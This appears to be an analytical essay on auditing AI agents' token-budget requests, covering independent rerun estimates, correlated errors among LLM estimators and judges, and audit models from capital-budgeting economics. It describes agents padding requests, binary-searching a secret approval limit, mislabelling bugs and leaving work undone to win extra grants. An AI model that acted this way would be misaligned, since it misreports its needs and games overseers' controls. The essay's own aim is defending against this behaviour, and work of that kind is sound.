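To get independent runs, the company can pick finished jobs at random and have an agent based on a different model do them again. The second agent starts from a copy of the original files and never sees the first solution. It also works from the user's own statement of the job, so a difference in cost between the two runs can reveal work that the requester added. If the company repeats one job in 50, its bill rises by about 2 percent.

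A single repeat proves little because two honest runs of the same job can differ by a factor of two, so an average over many jobs is more useful. If runs vary as much as Bai and colleagues found for software bugs, 30 repeats would be enough to estimate the typical ratio between the two agents' costs to within roughly 20 percent. The estimate would be less precise if each agent is better at different jobs.

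Models differ, so the ratio of the requester's token use to the second agent's need not be 1, but the company should look for changes in it. Suppose the requester used 0.9 times as many tokens as the second agent before anyone based budgets on its records, and now uses 1.35 times as many. The estimator can multiply the requester's recent costs by two-thirds to undo the increase. The ratio could also rise because the second agent has become more efficient, so the company should use the same version of that agent each time.

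Repeating jobs is a weak deterrent to padding. By the rule from Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, the chance of detection times the loss from being caught must at least equal the gain from faking. If the company repeats one job in 50 and recognizes padding in half of those it repeats, the chance of detection is 1 percent, so the loss must be at least 100 times the gain. The company also can't use this method for jobs that are unsafe to do twice, such as paying a supplier or emailing customers.

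### Should the method be secret?

Hiding how the estimator works slows attempts to manipulate it, but Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because details leak and outsiders can infer the rule from its decisions. Suppose a company automatically approves requests below a secret limit somewhere between 1 million and 5 million tokens. An agent could request 3 million, then 4 million if that was approved or 2 million if it wasn't. After five requests chosen this way, it would have narrowed the limit to a 125,000-token range. Agents that share their results could spread those requests over five ordinary jobs.

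Secrecy also makes a wrong estimate harder to contest. If the estimator uses past fixes for display bugs to estimate the work of fixing a crash, its P80 will be far too low. The user could spot that mistake immediately, but only if they can see which past jobs the estimator chose.

A reasonable compromise is for the company to publish the method, show the user the comparison jobs after the decision, and hide only which jobs it will repeat. Random selection of those jobs still works when everyone knows the rate. Agents can learn from the published method that calling a bug a crash brings a larger budget, so the label should come from the error log.

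### When two models make the same mistake

None of these protections helps if the requester and the estimator are wrong for the same reason. For example, both might leave out the tokens an agent uses to re-read its own history, and estimate 500,000 tokens for a job that needs 2 million. The grantor would then take the matching estimates as confirmation.

Language models make the same errors more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Having the same developer added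 only 2 percentage points to the agreement rate on one set and 7 on the other.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to estimating a cost. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure may be too high, because the researchers measured both models' errors against the same human ratings, and a mistake in one of those ratings makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

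Similarity can also make a model a lenient judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy explains. In a simple version of the measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each 90 percent accurate and their errors are independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If they do so on 91 percent instead, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for whether they chose the same wrong answer and how confident they were.

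Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. More capable models also made more similar mistakes. An estimator that resembles the requester might likewise overrate the requester's reasons for a large budget, although the study did not involve budgets.

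Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Suppose a requester and an estimator each badly underestimate 20 percent of jobs. Both will badly underestimate the same job 4 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 13 percent of the time if the correlation is 0.56.

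Using a different company's model helps little. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were right 66 percent of the time. A panel that mixed both kinds was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone.

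Adding more models does not solve the problem either. If the errors of N estimates have a correlation of ρ, the estimates are worth this many independent ones:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured a correlation of 0.906 between repeated estimates by one model and 0.591 between estimates by different models. Thirty estimates from one model are therefore equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, and 30 from different models to about 1.7. Averaging 30 estimates from the same model reduced the typical error by less than 2 percent. They tested small open models, so the figures may differ for larger ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5 percent of the items.

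A better safeguard is a different kind of estimator, such as a percentile of metered costs, which does not depend on any language model's assessment of the work. If models' estimates omit the cost of re-reading, the records still include it. Correcting a model's estimates with past results is only a partial substitute. When Fortuna and Bertalanič tried this, it removed the models' overall bias but not their shared errors on particular questions.

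### What could replace a contractor's liability?

The US Truth in Negotiations Act usually requires a defense contractor that negotiates a large contract without competition to certify that its cost data are accurate, complete and current. If they were not, the government can recover whatever the defective data added to the price. For example, a contractor that holds a $4 million quote for engines but shows the government an older one for $5 million may have to repay the difference. The duty covers facts but not forecasts, so a contractor does not have to repay money because an honest forecast proved too high.

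Congress recently narrowed this duty. According to the consulting firm HKA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the act raised the threshold for certified data from $2.5 million to $10 million. The act also required the department to exempt companies that have done no recent work under the full federal cost accounting standards, though officials can waive the exemption. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* adds that the act made a pilot program permanent for contracts above $50 million. Under that program, officials judge a price by actual cost and pricing data from purchases of the same or similar products, which comes close to replacing the requester's account with a reference class.

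An AI agent's request could separate factual claims from forecasts in the same way. "One run of the test suite prints 40,000 tokens" is a factual claim the harness can check, while "the repair will take six test runs" is a forecast. A program could compare every factual claim with the logs and flag the false ones.

It is less clear what an agent has to lose. The company could charge the team that runs the agent, but Google's teams kept reserving too much computing capacity even though they paid for it. The company could also review an agent more strictly after a false statement, but that affects behavior only if the agent remembers the consequence, its developer trains on it, or the company chooses models by their record. A new version may also start with a clean record. Training can penalize false statements directly, but in the earlier experiment on reported confidence, rewarding accuracy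 reduced exaggeration without ending it.

Weak penalties matter less when detection is nearly certain. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, deterrence requires a loss 20 times the gain when the chance of detection is 5 percent, but only 1.1 times the gain when it is 90 percent. They also find that someone who counts the harm of false accusations prefers frequent checks with mild penalties, while a firm that does not bear this harm prefers rare checks with severe ones. For software, checking every factual statement is practical because the harness already keeps the logs. But the forecast of six test runs is a judgment, and even if the repair takes only two, the logs can't show whether the agent expected that.

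## Turning the estimate into a decision on the request

The grantor must still use judgment when an independent estimate has a wide range, even if nobody has tampered with its inputs. In the running example, an agent asks for 3 million tokens to fix a bug, and the estimator gives a P50 of 1 million and a P95 of 4 million. The request is three times the median estimate, but some bugs do take that many tokens. The right response depends on how likely it is that the agent padded its request, and on how much harm each response would do if it didn't.

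### How likely is padding?

Suppose the need for tokens follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, the P95 is 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the two percentiles fix the spread:

standard deviation of the logarithm = ln(4 ÷ 1) ÷ 1.645 = 0.843

position of 3 million = ln(3 ÷ 1) ÷ 0.843 = 1.30 standard deviations above the median

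chance that a job needs 3 million or more = 9.6 percent

An honest agent would therefore need to ask for at least 3 million tokens about one time in ten. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests come from agents that ask for three times what they need, and the other 950 are honest. A padded request reaches 3 million whenever the job needs at least 1 million, which is half the time, so 25 of the padded requests are that large. So are 9.6 percent of the honest requests, or about 91. The grantor receives about 116 requests for 3 million tokens or more, and just over 21 percent of them are padded.

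The share of large requests that are padded depends heavily on the proportion of agents that pad and on the width of the estimate. The table shows this share for requests of at least 3 million tokens, with the P50 held at 1 million.

| Share of all requests that are padded | P95 of 2 million | P95 of 4 million | P95 of 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 85% | 21% | 12% |
| 20% | 96% | 57% | 39% |

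A request for 3 million is strong evidence of padding if the P95 is 2 million, because honest agents almost never need that much, but it is hardly evidence if the P95 is 8 million.

Even 21 percent is too high for this request, because that average includes much larger requests. About 11 percent of requests close to 3 million are padded, compared with about 40 percent of those close to 9 million.

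These figures also depend on honest agents asking for exactly what they need. If they asked for only half, as an optimistic agent might, few honest requests would reach 3 million, and 61 percent of all requests of at least that size would be padded. Modest padding is much harder to detect. If dishonest agents asked for only 50 percent more than they needed, about 10 percent of requests of at least 3 million would be padded.

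Nobody knows what share of AI agents' requests are padded, and surveys of human managers offer only a loose comparison. Rasmusen (1992) cites a survey of Fortune 500 firms in which 80 percent of respondents thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of these, 37 percent believed the exaggeration was intentional and 36 percent attributed it to inexperience. The survey collected opinions about revenue forecasts and did not measure padding.

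A company could estimate its own rate of padding by carefully reviewing a random sample of requests. If it found padding in 10 of 200, the true rate would probably be between 2.4 and 9 percent, and the 21 percent could be anywhere from 11 to 34 percent. The sample has to be random, because reviewing only the large requests would make padding look more common than it is.

### What each response would cost

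Suppose tokens cost $10 per million, a finished repair is worth $100, and the request for 3 million tokens has an 11 percent chance of being padded. An honest agent needs all 3 million, while a padding agent needs only 1 million but will spend whatever it gets. The table shows the company's average loss compared with giving the agent exactly what it needs.

| Response | Loss if the request is honest | Loss if it is padded | Average loss |
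|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 3 million | $0 | $20 | $2.20 |
| Refuse | $70 | $90 | $72.20 |
| Grant the P50 of 1 million, with no more later | $80 | $0 | $71.20 |
| Grant 1 million, then review for $1 | $1 | $0 | $0.89 |
| Have a program check an itemized explanation for 10 cents, catching half of padding | $0.10 | $10.10 | $1.20 |
| Have a person review it for $5, catching all padding | $5 | $5 | $5.00 |

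Refusing is a poor response to suspected padding because the bug still needs fixing. Granting only the estimated $10 of tokens is almost as bad, since an honest agent will use them up before finishing the repair. A human review costs more than approving the request.

The staged grant works best here, provided the agent can resume its work and an agent that padded its request still finishes within the first grant when it can. An agent that expects a second grant might instead leave work undone to get one. Checking the agent's itemized explanation against the harness's logs can expose this.

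An honest request may still not be worth its cost. The table assumes that the agent will fix the bug, but only one of the four past repairs that used at least 2 million tokens succeeded. The full request costs $30 and a fix is worth $100, so the company should approve it only if the chance of success is above 30 percent. A grantor who refuses should do so because the job is not worth its likely cost, and need not suspect the agent.

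### Setting the threshold

If F is the cost of a false alarm and M is what the company saves, after expenses, by challenging a padded request instead of missing it, a challenge pays when:

chance of padding > F ÷ (F + M)

A person's review costs $5 and prevents $20 of wasted tokens if the request is padded, so it is worthwhile when the chance of padding is above 25 percent. The program's check costs 10 cents and prevents an average of $10 of waste on a padded request, so it is worthwhile above 1 percent. Cutting the request to 1 million tokens with no appeal costs $80 if the agent was honest and saves $20 if it wasn't, so the grantor would need to be more than 80 percent sure that the request is padded. At an 11 percent chance of padding, only the program's check is worthwhile.

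Larger requests are more suspicious and waste more money when padded, so the company can use these probabilities to set size thresholds for checking requests. If 5 percent of requests are padded threefold, the program's check saves more than it costs for requests above about 1.1 million tokens, and a person's review does so above about 4.3 million. A person would then review 56 of every 1,000 requests, about 17 of them padded. The Pentagon's 10 percent rule did not depend on how uncertain the estimate was or what a challenge would cost.

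The limits also depend on how many of their spare tokens agents spend. If a padding agent used half of the excess and returned the rest, a person's review would not pay for itself until about 5.8 million tokens. If it returned all of the excess, padding would only tie up the money the company had set aside.

### Why a sensible policy leaves some waste

The calculation so far treats the share of padded requests as fixed, but agents may pad more or less depending on how the grantor responds. Economists have studied this problem in companies, where a division manager who asks headquarters for money knows more about the project than headquarters does.

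In *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, Antle and Eppen (1985) show that the best policy for headquarters can involve both slack, the excess in a padded budget, and rationing, which means withholding money that would have earned more than it cost.

For example, suppose a minor repair is worth $36 to the company and will cost $10, $20 or $30 in tokens, each equally likely. Only the agent knows the actual cost, and it spends everything it receives. If the company can't check the cost, an agent will always ask for the most it can get, so the company has to set the same budget for every repair. An agent that can't finish within that budget declines the job.

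| Budget for each repair | Share of repairs done | Average gain per request |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | One-third | $8.67 |
| $20 | Two-thirds | $10.67 |
| $30 | All | $6.00 |

The best budget is $20. It leaves $10 of slack in the cheapest repairs and rules out the most expensive ones, even though those would cost $30 and bring in $36. A $30 budget would allow them, but the company would then pay $30 for each of the other repairs too. This is why, in Antle and Eppen's model, headquarters requires a return on projects above its cost of capital.

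Even a well-run system can therefore have some slack and some rejected jobs, because the company doesn't know what the agent knows. A better independent estimate reduces the resulting loss. If the company knew each cost exactly, its average gain would be $16.

### Spending limits backed by audits

*The Capital Budgeting Process* (Harris and Raviv, 1996) adds audits, which are costly but reveal the truth about a project. In its solution, headquarters gives the manager a spending limit, and the manager can ask for more at the risk of an audit. According to *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016), the model assumes that the manager always benefits from a larger budget, that there are three possible kinds of private information, and that headquarters can audit at random. The first assumption fits an agent that isn't penalized for unused tokens.

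In the repair example, suppose an audit costs $5, and an agent caught padding gets nothing. The agent values finishing a repair as much as $10 of spare tokens. If S is the slack it would gain by padding and B is what an honest grant is worth to it, padding does not pay when:

chance of an audit ≥ S ÷ (S + B)

The company can approve every $10 request without an audit. An agent that needs $10 would gain $10 of slack by asking for $20, so the company has to audit half of the $20 requests. The agent would gain $20 of slack by asking for $30, so the company has to audit two-thirds of those requests. Agents then do best by asking for what they need, and the company's average gain rises from $10.67 to $14.06. Auditing every request above $10 would also keep agents honest, but the average gain would be only $12.67.

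Halac and Yared consider a manager who wants more than headquarters does, but not unlimited amounts. They prove that auditing every request is never best, however cheap audits are. The smallest requests are safe to approve because nobody gains by pretending to need so little. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause, which lets a manager who needs much more ask for an audit and receive the right amount.

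At intermediate audit costs, it can be better to audit only medium-sized requests and not the largest. For that to work, headquarters must be able to commit to decisions it will later regret, such as giving some managers more than the audit showed they needed. Without that commitment, the escape clause is again the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile.

Harris and Raviv find that even with audits, divisions with very productive uses for capital can get too little, and divisions with poor uses can get too much. The reason is easiest to see in Halac and Yared's version, where the manager always wants more and everyone below the audit threshold spends the same amount, regardless of how much the project warrants.

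### Why an imprecise audit can still deter padding

The 21 percent result shows that a large request is weak evidence against any one agent. But deterrence requires only that padding raise an agent's chance of losing its grant by enough to outweigh the gain.

Suppose the audit in the repair example is only as accurate as the Pentagon's independent estimates, which flagged 75 percent of the requests that were too low and 12 percent of the others. The company can compensate by auditing more often, checking two-thirds of the $20 requests and eight-ninths of the $30 ones. Some honest agents now lose their grants because of false alarms, but the company still gains an average of $12.77, compared with $10.67 without audits.

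To deter padding, an audit must have at least an S ÷ (S + B) chance of catching it, even if the company audits every request. For the $30 requests that is two-thirds, so an audit that caught padding only half the time would not deter it without a harsher penalty.

If audits deter all padding, they look useless, because every request they flag is a false alarm. A company that judged its audits by how much padding they found would probably stop them, and padding would become worthwhile again. Comparing the requests of agents that face audits with those of similar agents that do not is a better way to measure deterrence.

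All of this assumes that the agent has something to lose and responds to that risk, which is as doubtful here as it is for penalties on false statements. The theory is therefore a better guide to how a team will configure its agents than to what a particular model will do.

### Repeated requests

When an agent makes requests every day, the company has another way to discourage padding. *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting* (Malenko, 2018) extends Harris and Raviv's model to a manager whose projects arrive at random over many years. Headquarters gives the manager a spending account and tops it up over time. The manager pays for small projects from the account without review. Headquarters audits projects above a threshold and, if the manager's claim is true, pays for them in full without drawing on the account.

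The account discourages waste because money spent now is not available later. But paying for a very large project from the account would leave too little for later ones, so an audit becomes the cheaper safeguard. Headquarters should therefore audit such a project even when the account could cover it.

A company could give each team's agents 50 million tokens a month, let them draw on it for requests below 4.3 million, and have a person review anything larger. A team whose agents padded their small requests would run out sooner. This discourages padding only if the team cares about its later jobs. Malenko's proof also assumes that audits are always right and that a manager caught lying loses the whole account.

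Malenko's earlier draft, *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (2011), shows how a cheap but weak audit can work alongside a better, more expensive one. The best system then has two thresholds, with no audit for small projects, the cheap audit for medium ones and the expensive audit for the largest. The program's check and the person's review follow the same arrangement. If audits cost nothing, headquarters should review everything. The draft mentions a textile plant in India whose manager needed a superior who lived next door to approve even minor expenses.

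### Will the agent spend whatever the estimate allows?

Critics called the Pentagon's independent estimates self-fulfilling prophecies, and the same objection could apply to AI agents' budgets. If an agent spends whatever the estimate allows, the estimate will look accurate because it caused the spending. Park cites a similar warning about public works, where reference-class forecasting adds reserves and people are more likely to spend money that is available.

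McNicol and colleagues list signs that can show afterwards who was right, whichever figure set the budget.

| Budget set at | Signs that it was realistic | Signs that it was not |
|---|---|---|
| The independent estimate | The planned features cost little more than expected | Officials took money away without losing any features, or the service added features without new money |
| The service's own estimate | The planned features cost little more than expected | Officials added money but no features, or cut features to stay within the budget |

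The one program funded fully at the independent estimate showed neither sign of excess money. The service later added significant features but received extra money for them, and the program still overran by 20 to 25 percent after allowing for those additions.

One case settles very little, because nobody can know what the same program would have cost on the smaller budget. Suppose the service had asked for $100 million, the independent estimate was $195 million, and the program cost $240 million. On the smaller budget, the program might still have cost $240 million after several embarrassing requests for more, or stricter control might have kept the cost to $200 million. An overrun therefore doesn't show that the program had to spend as much as it did. The signs in the table could also miss waste spread thinly over many activities. McNicol and colleagues admit that such waste is hard to document,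 though they doubt it is often important.

Other evidence is mixed. *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending* (Siemroth, 2023) cites a 2007 survey of Defense Department staff in charge of spending, in which 95 percent said year-end spending had an efficiency problem. On average, they estimated that 32 percent of it went on low-priority items or was at least partly wasted. But in the department's database of 138 weapons programs, 19 apparently cost at least 20 percent less than their budgets. If those programs delivered everything planned, they had more money than they needed and did not spend it all.

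Spare money in a budget, or slack, is not always wasted. Arya, Fellingham and colleagues (2000) contrast the view of slack as a private gain for managers with another that links it to innovation. A coding agent with tokens left over might run one more test and find a second bug, or it might reread files it already understands.

The practical risk depends on what happens to unspent money. Siemroth reports an earlier finding that letting an agency carry unused funds into the next year can reduce wasteful spending. A spending account for AI agents has the same advantage, because tokens saved on one bug remain available for the next.

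### An experiment with AI agents

McNicol and colleagues say that a proper test would need a set of programs with independent estimates well above the services' figures, some funded at the independent estimate and some at the service's figure. The Pentagon cannot build the same weapon twice to compare budgets, but a company can easily make that comparison by giving an agent the same bug under each budget, starting from identical copies of the code.

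The company could take 200 bugs for which the independent estimate is well above the agent's request, and have two separate copies of the agent work on each bug, one under each budget, so that neither could learn from the other. If token use varies between runs as much as Bai and colleagues found, 200 pairs should usually be enough to detect a 10 percent difference in spending. At 1.6 million tokens a run and $10 per million, the experiment would cost about $6,400.

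What the agent is told about its budget may affect its spending as much as the limit itself does. To separate the two effects, the company could run the agent on each bug a third time, telling it the lower figure while the harness enforces the higher one. If the agent fixes just as many bugs but spends less than when it knows the higher figure, then telling it about the higher budget raises spending. In that case, the company could tell the agent only the lower figure and keep the higher limit as a reserve.

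Token counts alone would not show whether the agent wasted the extra tokens. The company should also record whether each repair passes tests the agent has not seen, how many files the agent reread, and whether it changed code unrelated to the bug. Reviewers should judge the results without knowing the agent's budget.

Suppose the lower budget produces 100 working repairs for 200 million tokens, and the higher one produces 101 for 300 million. The objection would be largely right, because the extra 100 million tokens produced only one more repair. If the higher budget produced 150 repairs instead, each repair would still take 2 million tokens, and the lower budget would have been cutting off useful work. Defense data cannot show which of these outcomes would occur, because each program has only one budget and one final cost.
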